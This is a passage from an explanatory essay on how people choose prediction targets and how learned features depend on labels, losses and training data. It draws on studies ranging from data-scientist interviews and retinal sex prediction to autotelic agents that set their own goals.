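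A student with a predicted average of 3.2 and an actual average of 2.7 would score −0.5. While teaching first-year students, the data scientist found that those with low scores were more willing to copy homework, and the scores matched later records of who stayed and graduated. This is some evidence for the measure, but the gap between predicted and actual grades reflects everything that affects grades but not test scores. A hard-working student would also get a negative score if their school marked strictly or they were often ill.

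Colleagues can reject a target that combines several measurements, even when it is more valid. A data scientist in education built a statistical model that inferred students' "engagement" from such a combination. When the model showed that a new product feature had not improved engagement, the engineers and product managers doubted the model instead of the feature. The data scientist went back to using single outcomes that these colleagues regarded as "hard data".

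Teams also borrowed targets and measures of success from earlier projects. The essay-scoring team first judged its model by a standard measure of agreement with human graders, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The model that did best on this measure almost never gave the top score of six, and some students rewrote an essay dozens of times trying to get one. The squared penalty probably contributed to the rarity of sixes. If an essay has a 40 per cent chance of deserving a six, 40 per cent a five and 20 per cent a four, the expected penalty is 1.2 for predicting six and 0.6 for predicting five. The team switched to a measure that left students some chance of a perfect score.

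When a good measure existed for only some cases, data scientists used it to check one that was easier to obtain. The developer of the tutoring platform wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers, but had reading-test scores from only a few schools. A model predicted those scores reasonably well from how students worked through an early lesson, so the developer used its predictions for the remaining students. At other times, people kept the same target but refined its definition. The data scientist in animal health and a vet went through 20 to 30 rounds of rules for deciding from clinical notes whether a pet had a disease, and stopped when the rules still got about 10 per cent of cases wrong.

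A hospital data scientist was building a model to flag general-care patients at risk of coeliac disease, and an early version predicted test results well. The data scientist then realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already seemed ill, while the hospital meant to use the model on everyone. The team found no workaround and dropped the project, although it was nearly finished and several colleagues strongly supported it. The data scientist later learned of a statistical method that suits this kind of data but that people trained in machine learning seldom study.

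The interviewees were experienced people whom the researchers found through their professional contacts, and they gave these accounts from memory. They also described the role of doctors and teachers, whom the researchers did not interview. The study therefore documents a range of methods without showing how common each one is.

### How features are designed at work

Practitioners can use a column of data as it is, clean it, compute a new one from it or arrange for someone to record what is missing. *Toward Feature Engineering with Human and AI's Knowledge* (2024), a study based on interviews and a survey of data scientists and engineers, describes feature engineering as work that needs both technical skill and domain knowledge.

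In one example from Guerdan and colleagues' interviews, a data scientist wanted to identify students who were using hints to get through a lesson without trying to learn. Counting correct answers was not enough, because a student can make an effort, use a hint and still get the question wrong. Engaged students took longer to respond, however, so the data scientist combined accuracy, response time and use of hints. The program already recorded all three, but somebody had to know that a long pause before a wrong answer might mean the student was trying.

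The choice of features depends on law and cost as well as on what people know. CarCorp could not legally use exact credit scores, and it could not judge the value of Experian's data without paying for them. In the diabetes project, the data scientist chose kidney disease as the target because it suited the available blood markers. Textbooks usually present these steps in the opposite order, with the target chosen before the features.

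People also revise labels as they go. Guerdan and colleagues cite a study in which Michael Muller and co-authors interviewed fifteen data scientists whose teams created labels by hand. Some teams wrote detailed instructions before anyone labelled a case, others revised the instructions during the work, and others improvised.

Software can do some of this work by generating features automatically. *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (2019) reports interviews with 20 data scientists at IBM about the prospect of automating much of their job. If a program can build features and train a model in seconds, a team can try many more targets in an afternoon. This could help them find a better target or tempt them to choose whichever gives the best results.

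### An experiment with fast feedback

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested these possibilities with 48 science and engineering students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. The participants imagined working for a university during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one scenario they had to identify students with mental health problems and offer them therapy, and in the other they had to identify students whose academic performance had dropped and offer them tutoring.

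For each scenario, the participants received ten yes-or-no survey answers that could serve as targets. They could use one answer, or combine two so that a student counted as a case if either answer was yes, which gave 10 + 45 = 55 candidates. For mental health, the answers ranged from "frequently feel worried about mental health" to "frequently washing hands". The researchers chose the answers so that the more relevant ones were generally harder to predict.

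When a participant picked a candidate, the program trained a logistic regression, a simple model, and reported its sensitivity, the share of actual cases it found. The program had four versions. One let people build and test candidates without suggestions. Another listed all 55 candidates in order of sensitivity, and a third listed them in order of relevance. The fourth showed both scores and listed first the candidates that no other candidate could beat on one score without losing on the other. Each participant used a different version for each of the two scenarios, so 24 people used each version.

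The program estimated relevance by text similarity. A language model turned the wording of each candidate and the wording of the goal into lists of numbers, or vectors, and the score was the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is close to 1 when the texts are very similar in meaning and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Since people might disagree with this score, each participant also judged which of two candidates was more relevant, for 30 random pairs per scenario, before choosing a target. From these judgements the researchers calculated a second relevance score, β, for every candidate, using a standard formula for paired comparisons:

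probability that people judge i more relevant than j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The table compares the targets people finally chose. Each number is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by a typical spread of scores within the groups. A positive number means the first version in the row led to higher scores. A dash means the paper gives no effect size for that comparison.

| Versions compared | Relevance by text similarity | Relevance by participants' judgements | Sensitivity |
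|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores v. free exploration | 1.16 | 0.75 | −0.84 |
| Relevance list v. free exploration | 1.14 | – | – |
| Both scores v. sensitivity list | 1.34 | 0.84 | −1.13 |
| Relevance list v. sensitivity list | 1.33 | 0.78 | −0.84 |

People who explored freely or used the sensitivity list chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. These are large effects. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 1.16 would mean that the average person who saw both scores chose a more relevant target than about 88 per cent of those who explored freely.

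The order in which participants considered candidates suggests how this happened. Those who explored freely tended to start with highly relevant candidates and move towards ones with higher sensitivity. Those who saw relevance scores also looked for higher sensitivity, but gave up less relevance. One participant who used the sensitivity list had already chosen a target, then noticed that other candidates scored higher and thought of reasons they might be relevant after all. In the questionnaires, participants described their final targets as moderately relevant whichever version they had used, so those who chose less relevant targets did not seem to notice.

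The advantage of showing people relevance scores looks larger when relevance is measured by text similarity, partly because the program showed them that same score. When participants judged relevance themselves, the effects were smaller, and the difference between seeing both scores and free exploration was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). The evidence that a list ranked by sensitivity leads people to less relevant choices is therefore firmer than the evidence that free exploration does. The two measures of relevance agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, participants' judgements matched the text score at 0.43 for mental health and 0.53 for academic performance. In a separate check, however, four students agreed with each other only about as well, at 0.45 and 0.49.

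Guo and colleagues call this drift "performance bias", but the participants had no correct answer to find, and giving up some relevance can be sensible. Doctors would most like twelve hours' warning of sepsis, but a reliable three-hour warning may help more patients. An earlier version of the study by Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025), which has the same title, cites a comparison of four ways to frame sepsis prediction. Depending on the framing, there were between 15 and 750 cases without sepsis for every case with it. At 750 to one, even a fairly accurate model gives mostly false alarms. Choosing hand-washing as a sign of poor mental health is harder to defend, because a model that finds every frequent hand-washer may still miss most students who need therapy.

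The study's design also partly created the conflict between relevance and sensitivity. For the academic scenario, the researchers reused the mental health data under new names and gave the most relevant name to the answer that was hardest to predict. Choosing a target by performance would do no harm where the most relevant target is also the easiest to predict. The participants were students who spent at most 15 minutes on each choice, and a specialist might care less about sensitivity or reject the text score. The 2025 version, with 20 participants, found the same tendency when the program suggested targets by performance, but it is not independent confirmation because the same researchers produced it.

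### Deciding before or after the first results

In all these projects people chose the target, as the practice claim holds, but they changed their minds when records were missing, when a model failed or when a colleague objected. They were therefore still deciding what a "maximally predictive" model would have to predict while they were modelling. In the diabetes project, for example, the data scientist looked for a target to suit the available features.

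One proposal is to make teams register their target and measure of success before they train a model, as some scientists register their hypotheses before an experiment. This would stop a team from gradually switching to whatever is easy to predict, but Guerdan and colleagues argue that it would also block useful changes. For example, the essay-scoring team would have had to keep a measure under which almost nobody could get a six.

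They suggest that teams instead set a minimum standard for each criterion in advance and remain free to change the target. At CarCorp, such a standard could have required evidence that dealers valued leads with scores above 500 before anyone tried to predict them. In several of the projects they studied, people had gradually lowered their standard of validity to gain accuracy or simplicity, and a written minimum would make this easier to notice. It would not have exposed the flaw in the coeliac project unless somebody had asked why doctors had tested those patients and not others.

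## Experiments on features that networks learn for themselves

The data scientist who wanted to spot students misusing hints had to work out that response times mattered. With a deep network, nobody has to work out such features by hand, because training adjusts the features along with the rest of the network. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) say the key aspect of deep learning is that the layers of features are "not designed by human engineers".

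They explain the advantage with Samoyeds, which are white dogs that look like wolves. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have hardly any pixels in common, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds may look almost identical. A simple rule that adds up pixel values cannot group the two Samoyeds together and also separate the Samoyed from the wolf. Engineers therefore used to design measurements that differed between kinds of animal but stayed the same when an animal moved. In a trained network, the first layer typically detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and the third may combine these into shapes that correspond to parts of familiar objects.

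Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from the history of artificial intelligence that building researchers' own knowledge into programs helped at first but later held progress back, while general methods improved as computers became cheaper. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened with Go twenty years later. Computer vision researchers have since discarded their hand-designed detectors for edges and other visual features. Sutton wants people to build in only methods of discovery, not what people have already discovered.

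This is good evidence against designing features by hand, but Sutton's examples all had a settled target. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a speech recogniser is right when its transcript matches the words someone spoke. His history therefore shows that general methods are better at reaching a target, but not where the target comes from when it isn't already settled.

Sutton also concedes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. In convolution, a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so if it can detect an edge in one corner, it can detect that edge anywhere. This suits photographs, in which nearby pixels belong together and an object can appear in any position. It would make little sense for a hospital's table, where the column next to age might be blood pressure or postcode. Hinton, Bengio and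 LeCun (2015) acknowledged the need for such assumptions in *Deep Learning*, a tutorial from the same year as their review. They listed "powerful priors" among four ingredients of progress towards AI, along with data, flexible models and computing power.

### Predicting sex from a photograph of the retina

Networks can learn some features that no expert could have designed at the time. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. When they tested the networks on other patients, the area under the curve (AUC) for sex was 0.97. This means that, given a randomly chosen man and woman, the network rates the man as more likely to be male 97 per cent of the time. Eye specialists had not known that one could tell a person's sex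 from the retina.

The researchers did not tell the network which vessels or colours to measure, but they made many other choices. They selected seven things to predict: age, gender, smoking, body mass index, two measures of blood pressure, and HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels. They used an existing network design, Inception-v3, and trained one model for yes-or-no labels and another for numerical ones to keep the losses on similar scales. They stopped training when performance on a separate set of photographs no longer improved, and averaged the results of ten networks.

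The results varied widely with the label. For one group of British volunteers, the predictions accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in age but only 13 per cent of the variation in body mass index. For a group of mostly diabetic patients in the United States, the predictions accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in HbA1c. If the researchers had tried to predict only body mass index and HbA1c, they would have had little reason to think retinal photographs contained surprising information.

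The label for sex involved a choice too. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, repeated the experiment with photographs from UK Biobank, a large British research database. Its gender field combines health service records with changes that some participants made. For one test photograph, the recorded sex differed from the person's genetic sex. The model's prediction matched the genetic sex, but the researchers had to count it as an error because they had chosen the recorded sex as the label.

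The choice of input also matters. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, predicted sex in a mixed group of eye patients from three kinds of image. The AUC was 0.80 for ordinary photographs of the retina, 0.84 for single cross-sections from a scanner that shows its layers in depth, and 0.90 for full three-dimensional scans.

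Researchers can also change which features are useful by choosing whose eyes to include. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, studied only people with diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the blood vessels of the retina. They chose 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, severity of disease and HbA1c. If the men had been older, for example, a network could have used signs of age to predict sex. Matching the groups by age made those signs of little use.

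Delavari and colleagues' two networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the predictions highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and outer vessels in men. In earlier research on healthy eyes, such maps had highlighted much the same areas in both sexes. Delavari and colleagues suggest that the disease may affect men and women differently. This is only a hypothesis, since a heat map locates a useful pattern without identifying it.

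Specialists have since learned what some of the cues are. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a conference abstract, reports that male eyes have longer and more branched retinal vessels and a darker area around the optic disc. Before training on these cues, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling men's retinas from women's, but they improved markedly afterwards.

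*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 42 hand-designed measurements, including the angles of vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour at nine places. It classifies 80.4 per cent of people over 40 correctly. The researchers included the fovea, at the centre of the retina, among the nine places because heat maps from deep networks had highlighted it. Korot and colleagues' network classified 86.5 per cent of its test photographs correctly. The comparison is rough, since the two groups of people differed and Yamashita and colleagues left out eyes they could not measure, but it suggests that measurements people understand can capture much of the signal. Yamashita and colleagues still describe the cues behind the deep network's predictions as elusive.

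*Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* makes the stronger claim that deep learning from labels can find only what experts have defined beforehand. The retinal studies support this for the label but not for the features. Experts had defined male and female long before anyone suspected a link between sex and the branching of retinal vessels.

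### How the target enters the features

An untrained network has random weights, so its first features are arbitrary. To improve them, the computer passes an example through the layers, compares the output with the label and works out how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient. The computer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with more examples until the average error stops falling.

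Suppose the hospital trains a very small network with two inputs, a score for abnormal test results and a score for visits to doctors. The network computes one feature, h, and makes its prediction from it:

h = w₁ × tests + w₂ × visits

prediction = v × h

If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the first weight is

(prediction − label) × v × tests

and the gradient for the second is the same with visits in place of tests.

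Let w₁ and w₂ both start at 0.5 and v at 1. Anna is ill but avoids doctors, so she scores 2 for tests and 0 for visits. Ben scores 0 for tests and 2 for visits. The feature and the prediction are both 1 for each of them. For simplicity, assume that illness exactly follows test results and cost exactly follows visits.

| Label | Anna's label | Ben's label | Average gradient for w₁ | Average gradient for w₂ | New w₁ | New w₂ |
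|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cost | 0 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The new weights result from one training step of a tenth of the gradient. In this step, v stays at 1 because Anna's and Ben's contributions to its gradient cancel. If the hospital keeps training on illness, h will come to depend only on test results, or only on visits if it trains on cost. The hospital's choice of label therefore determines the feature, even though nobody designed it.

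In a deeper network, the computer finds the gradient for each earlier layer by working backwards from the output with the chain rule of calculus, a procedure LeCun and colleagues call backpropagation. The difference between prediction and label is a factor in the gradient of every weight, so changing the label can change even the features closest to the raw data. The choice of loss also affects the features. Other things being equal, a patient whose prediction is $50,000 too low affects the gradient 50 times as much under squared error as one whose prediction is $1,000 too low, while under absolute error the two affect it equally.

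Engineers can also prevent the label from changing the earlier features by fixing the weights that compute them. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC of about 0.67 for predicting sex with an Inception-v3 network in which only the last layers were trained. Poplin and colleagues reached 0.97 with the same design, but they trained it on far more varied data, so the fixed layers may explain only part of the difference.

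### Patterns people cannot see

Training a network on human labels does not ensure that it uses the features that people use. Ilyas and co-authors showed this in 2019 by altering photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice, but enough for a trained network to put them in a different class. They then gave each photograph the label of that other class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures could still recognise many cats in ordinary photographs. The faint patterns that had misled the first network must therefore also occur in real pictures of cats, where they help to predict the label.

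Whether a network should use such patterns depends on what people want from it. Suppose a faint pattern has a value of +0.1 in every photograph of a cat and −0.1 in every photograph of a dog, while a visible shape has a value of +1 or −1 and indicates the right animal 90 per cent of the time. An ordinary objective favours the faint pattern because it is always right. But if engineers require the answer to withstand any change of up to 0.2 in each value, the shape is the better choice. Such a change can turn +0.1 into −0.1 and make the faint pattern wrong every time, while the shape is still right 90 per cent of the time.

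In symbols, ordinary training minimises the average of L(f(x), y), where x is a photograph, y its label, f the network and L the loss. Robust training instead minimises the average of

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

The engineers set ε according to how small a change they think should never matter. The photographs do not determine it, and the choice of ε affects which features the network learns.

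In medicine, researchers may be looking for patterns that people cannot see. Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 714 photographs that specialists or a quality-checking program had judged too poor to grade. It still predicted sex correctly in 77 per cent of them. The researchers attribute this to subtle differences in brightness that people probably cannot see. Robust training might have removed some of these cues.

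### Texture, shape and the choice of training method

Geirhos and co-authors tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the surface of a chair. People mostly named the object that supplied the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet photographs tended to classify the images by texture. The researchers then retrained a network on pictures whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This network relied much more on shape.

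In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original conclusion. The borrowed textures also contained colours and bits of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture's class a stronger signal. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. The test also forced a choice between two cues, and a network might follow texture when the cues conflict but still recognise most ordinary objects without it.

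Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that preserves edges. They cut each picture into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, then used a finer grid to disrupt the shapes of parts. Twenty people took the same test and saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

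A ResNet-50, a standard network for images, kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy on images without fine texture, and 83 per cent when researchers shuffled large pieces of the images. When they shuffled small pieces, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. The researchers conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

The gap between 80 and 28 per cent is less decisive than it looks as a comparison of texture and local shape, because the two alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, taken at nearly the same settings, the filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the fine shuffling left about 18 per cent of the shape. A filter that removed more texture might have done more damage.

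Their comparison between training methods is firmer, because both networks were tested on the same shuffled pictures. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 per cent of its accuracy under fine shuffling, more than twice the share kept by one trained with a basic recipe. Burgert and colleagues think the likely causes are longer training, more varied alterations of the training pictures and stronger penalties on complicated solutions. Engineers who adopt such a recipe to improve accuracy may unintentionally change what the network relies on. The result fits earlier research that Burgert and colleagues cite, in which Hermann and co-authors traced the preference for texture mainly to training objectives and image alterations rather than network design.

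Networks for different fields also rely on different cues. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs rely most on shape, those for medical images rely most on colour, and those for satellite images rely more strongly on texture. Reliance on texture is therefore not a general property of deep learning, and a training method that suits everyday photographs may be wrong for retinal images.

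### Simple features and features learned first

Even when two features are equally useful for the task, a network may represent one much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The networks had to output an easy feature, which was the value of one input, and a hard one, which was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were irrelevant.

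After training, the networks identified both features in new strings without error. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer's activity each feature explained. Suppose this activity consists of two numbers. If the easy feature switches the first number between −3 and 3, the hard feature switches the second between −1 and 1, and each value is equally common, the variances are 9 and 1. The easy feature then explains 90 per cent of the variation and the hard one 10 per cent, even though both can be read off without error.

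The easy feature dominated in the real networks too. It grew stronger while the networks were learning the hard feature, long after they had mastered the easy one. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation, the points formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Anyone looking at this plot could have concluded that the networks computed only the easy feature.

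The researchers then changed the order of training. Teaching the easy feature first changed little, since the networks would have learned it first anyway. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. There are several ways to compute a hard feature from its four inputs, so the researchers also counted all the activity that depended on those inputs. By this broader measure, the gap disappeared if the hard feature came first, but remained large if the networks learned both together.

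People may choose the training order for convenience. If the hospital first trains a network to predict age and later adds chronic illness, the network's internal features may represent age more strongly than if the order were reversed, even when both versions make the same predictions. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that the model outputs earlier also tend to be represented more strongly. Lampinen and colleagues found these tendencies across several kinds of network, but warn that some combinations of task, network and training method weaken or reverse them.

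### Training without human labels

Most data are unlabelled, but a network can learn features from them if the data already contain the answers to its training task. Around 2006, for example, researchers trained networks layer by layer to reconstruct their own inputs, then adapted them to particular tasks using a smaller number of labelled examples. LeCun and colleagues report that this worked remarkably well for recognising handwritten digits and detecting pedestrians when labels were scarce.

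This approach assumes, as Bengio and colleagues state explicitly, that some of the factors that explain the inputs also explain much of the eventual target, so features useful for describing the data are also useful for predicting the label. The assumption can fail in a hospital's records, for example, where much of the variation could come from differences in how departments write their notes and have little to do with illness. Bengio and colleagues also considered it an open question which objective a network should have in order to learn good features.

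In contrastive learning, the computer makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It then trains a network to give similar outputs for the two copies and different outputs for other pictures. A common loss for one copy is

−log [e^(similarity to the other copy) / sum of e^(similarity) over the other copy and the rest of the pictures]

Suppose there is just one other picture, with a similarity of 0. If the similarity between the copies is 2, the loss is 0.13. If the network also represents colour, and the computer has changed the colours of one copy, the similarity might fall to 1 and the loss would rise to 0.31. Training therefore pushes the network to discard colour.

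Xiao and co-authors pointed out in 2020 that training a network to ignore changes of colour helps it recognise a car whatever its paint, but also makes it discard information that might identify a bird or a flower. They proposed giving the network several separate sets of features, each sensitive to a different kind of change.

The retinal studies suggest that the problem also matters in medicine. Yamashita and colleagues found that the area around the optic disc is greener in women, and Burgert and colleagues found that colour is especially important to medical networks. A hospital that used a standard contrastive recipe on retinal photographs could lose these colour cues before anyone had chosen a target. Delavari and colleagues made a similar choice when they flipped all their pictures of right eyes to look like left eyes. Flipping helps a network predict sex, because each part of the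 retina then appears in the same place, but it would prevent the network from predicting which eye a photograph shows.

Researchers also use unlabelled images to look for signs of disease. They train a model on normal scans and examine whatever it fails to reproduce or flags as unusual. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, conclude that these methods can find known markers of retinal disease without labels, and call this unbiased. But they also report that the methods favour markers with strong contrast and clear edges and have difficulty with fainter ones, which is a bias in the technical sense. One likely source is a loss that compares pixels, because a diffuse change alters pixel values much less than a bright spot does. Somebody also has to decide which scans count as normal.

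Large language models get most of their features from next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model is trained to predict each one from the text before it. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to write labels. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers first valued such models mainly for their help with other tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe a speech recogniser that got 17.2 per cent of words wrong with an older statistical model for predicting the next word, and 14.4 per cent wrong when a network replaced that model.

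People still choose to predict the next token rather than, say, missing words in the middle of a sentence. They also choose the collection of text, or corpus, that supplies the correct answers. Suppose a hospital's notes contain the word "chest" 1,000 times, followed by "pain" 700 times and by "X-ray" 300 times. If the earlier text doesn't help the model tell which word comes next, its average loss is lowest when it gives "pain" a probability of 70 per cent. Suppose an engineer then removes short documents to improve quality, and unintentionally deletes radiology reports containing 250 of the 300 uses of "chest X-ray". The best probability for "pain" rises to 700/750, or 93 per cent.

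Real filters are based on similar judgements. To train GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, OpenAI filtered web pages partly by how closely they resembled collections of text that its researchers considered high quality. People chose those collections, although nobody labelled each page in the final corpus.

### Automating the work on tables

Software can now do much of the work of turning a table of data into a model. Korot and colleagues, who were clinicians, tested how far automation could go with images. They built their model without writing code, using Google's AutoML service, which automatically searches for a network design and training settings. Their model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, close to the 0.97 that Google's engineers had achieved with ten times as many photographs.

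The clinicians still chose the label and prepared the data. Two retina specialists inspected the test photographs and found about a third too poor to use. The clinicians also had to decide whose eyes to test. On photographs from an eye hospital, accuracy was 85 per cent for people without disease at the centre of the retina and 69 per cent for people with it.

The service also limited which targets the clinicians could choose. It could not predict a continuous number, so they had to divide age into bands, and their attempts to predict the right band failed. Poplin and colleagues had predicted age to within about three years from the same kind of photograph.

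Hollmann and co-authors trained TabPFN, a newer system for tables, on millions of artificial tables. When a user gives it a table with answers in only some rows, it fills in the rest without further training. Its developers wrote the recipes that generated the artificial tables, so their choices helped determine which patterns it tends to find, much as the tasks did for Baxter's learner.

Relational foundation models do something similar for databases with several linked tables, such as patients, admissions and prescriptions. An analyst would otherwise have to combine these tables into features by hand. With KumoRFM, a 2025 model of this kind, the user writes a short query that specifies what to predict, for whom and over what period.

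Other systems use a language model to create features. In CAAFE (2023), the language model reads a description of a data table and writes code that computes new columns. The system keeps a new column only if it improves predictions on held-out rows.

| System | What it automates | Source of the target | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AutoML, as Korot and colleagues used it | Network design and training settings | The clinicians chose recorded sex | Google's training procedure, and the clinicians' tests |
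| TabPFN | Learning from a new table | The user chooses a column | The developers' loss, and the user's tests |
| KumoRFM | Combining linked tables | The user writes a query | The developers' loss, and the user's tests |
| CAAFE | Inventing new columns | The user chooses a column | The developers' rule for keeping a column |

All four systems start with a target that a person has supplied, unlike systems that also generate their own tasks or rewards. Automation may make a poor target more harmful. In the earlier example about arrests, adding neighbourhood made the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. A program that kept every column that improved the score would keep neighbourhood, and it could test hundreds of similar columns in the time an analyst needs to question one. A language model might leave the column out by using information from outside the table about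 how police patrols affect arrest records, but this would lower its score if it were judged only on predicting arrests.

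## Systems built to set their own tasks and rewards

The origin claim holds that every goal a machine has traces back to human choices. The automated systems described so far are an easy test of it, because a person picked the target in each one. A harder test is a system whose designers tried to let it choose its own goals. Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that current AI cannot generate, adjust or abandon goals, and that its goals exist only as prompts, reward functions and task specifications supplied from outside. They base this on a comparison between AI and brains, and did not test any systems.

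Many of the systems relevant here use reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.9², or 0.81, now. An engineer normally writes the reward function.

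### Agents that practise goals they generate

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate and pursue their own goals. They define a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot that pushes a block around a table, z might be a pair of coordinates, and R might equal 1 when the block is within a centimetre of that point and 0 otherwise. A robot that picks its own coordinates and scores itself with R can practise for weeks without anyone assigning it a task.

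Somebody still has to decide that goals are positions of the block rather than sounds it could make, and that getting within a centimetre counts as success. In the standard version of this kind of training, engineers define both the set of goals and the rewards. Colas and colleagues want agents to learn these too, and review methods for this. But *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) reports that most autotelic agents come with one or several goal spaces already built in. The goal space was also built in for *HERAKLES* (2025), in which a language model directs a smaller network that stores mastered behaviours as reusable skills. The paper's conclusion lists the externally provided goal space as a limitation.

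Other agents have no explicit goals and instead receive a reward for exploring. Researchers call such a reward intrinsic because it does not come from the task. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared these agents with adults and with children aged 8 to 12. All played Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fend off monsters. The people played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated objective and no visible score.

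The researchers trained 13 agents with each reward, for a million steps each. One reward encouraged entropy, which is high when an agent spreads its time over many different situations. Another encouraged information gain, which the researchers measured by adding up log(1 + N), where N is the number of times a player has tried an action in a situation. The first try adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10, so repeating an action in the same situation adds less each time. A control group received a reward for reaching the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe.

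Adults explored further than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five of the study's scores. The information-gain agents did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map. The comparison is uneven because people bring a lifetime of experience to a new game, while the agents started with none. It still shows how much an "intrinsic" reward depends on the designer, since the researchers chose a reward formula for every trained agent, while nobody told the adults what to seek.

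Choosing the formula did not guarantee the result either. The agents rewarded for entropy ended up with less of it than the other trained agents. The researchers' measure of entropy ignored movement and merged similar situations, so it may have differed from what the reward encouraged. Lidayan and colleagues also cite cases where intrinsic rewards led agents to fixate on a source of random noise, because noise is always new.

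Language models can state goals in words, so their designers do not need to supply a list of coordinates. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and ran it in the folder that held its own code. In each run, the agent writes itself a task, writes and runs code to solve it, and then saves a summary to a file that it can read in the next run. If a user proposes a task, the agent may refine or replace it. The statement that AI cannot generate or adjust goals is therefore false if read literally.

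Over repeated runs without a user, the agent set itself modest goals. It made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter and several programs to recognise square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to the training data, where such exercises are common. The agent explored its folder only if the system prompt (the designers' standing instructions) encouraged it to, and then it often read the same files repeatedly. When it failed to record a finished task, it proposed the same one in the next run.

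These are informal observations of one small model, and a stronger one might well propose more interesting tasks. But as Nachkov and colleagues point out, its architecture, its training and even an instruction as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment" would still constrain what it proposes.

Some designers set the highest goal and leave the rest to the model. Su (2026), in *Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model–Driven AI Systems*, gives a system the objective of "living better", defined as long-term survival, stability and performance. When a reading falls outside its normal range, the system forms a question, such as whether to stop or repair something, and turns the answer into a task. In a 20-day simulation with limited food, systems that also considered the state of other agents had over 60 per cent fewer "no-eat events" than systems that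 considered only themselves and their surroundings. Su chose both the objective and the simulated world, in which eating served that objective. In *OpenSkill* (2026), an agent learns new skills from public documents and invents its own practice tests, without rewards or demonstrations, but it starts from a task in a prompt.

### A rule for choosing the next goal

An agent that can state any goal needs some way to choose among them. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) looks for one based on subjective functions, which are higher-level objectives defined in terms of features of the agent, such as what it currently expects. An ordinary objective, such as the score in a game, is the same for every player, but two agents in the same room could follow the same subjective function and pursue different goals.

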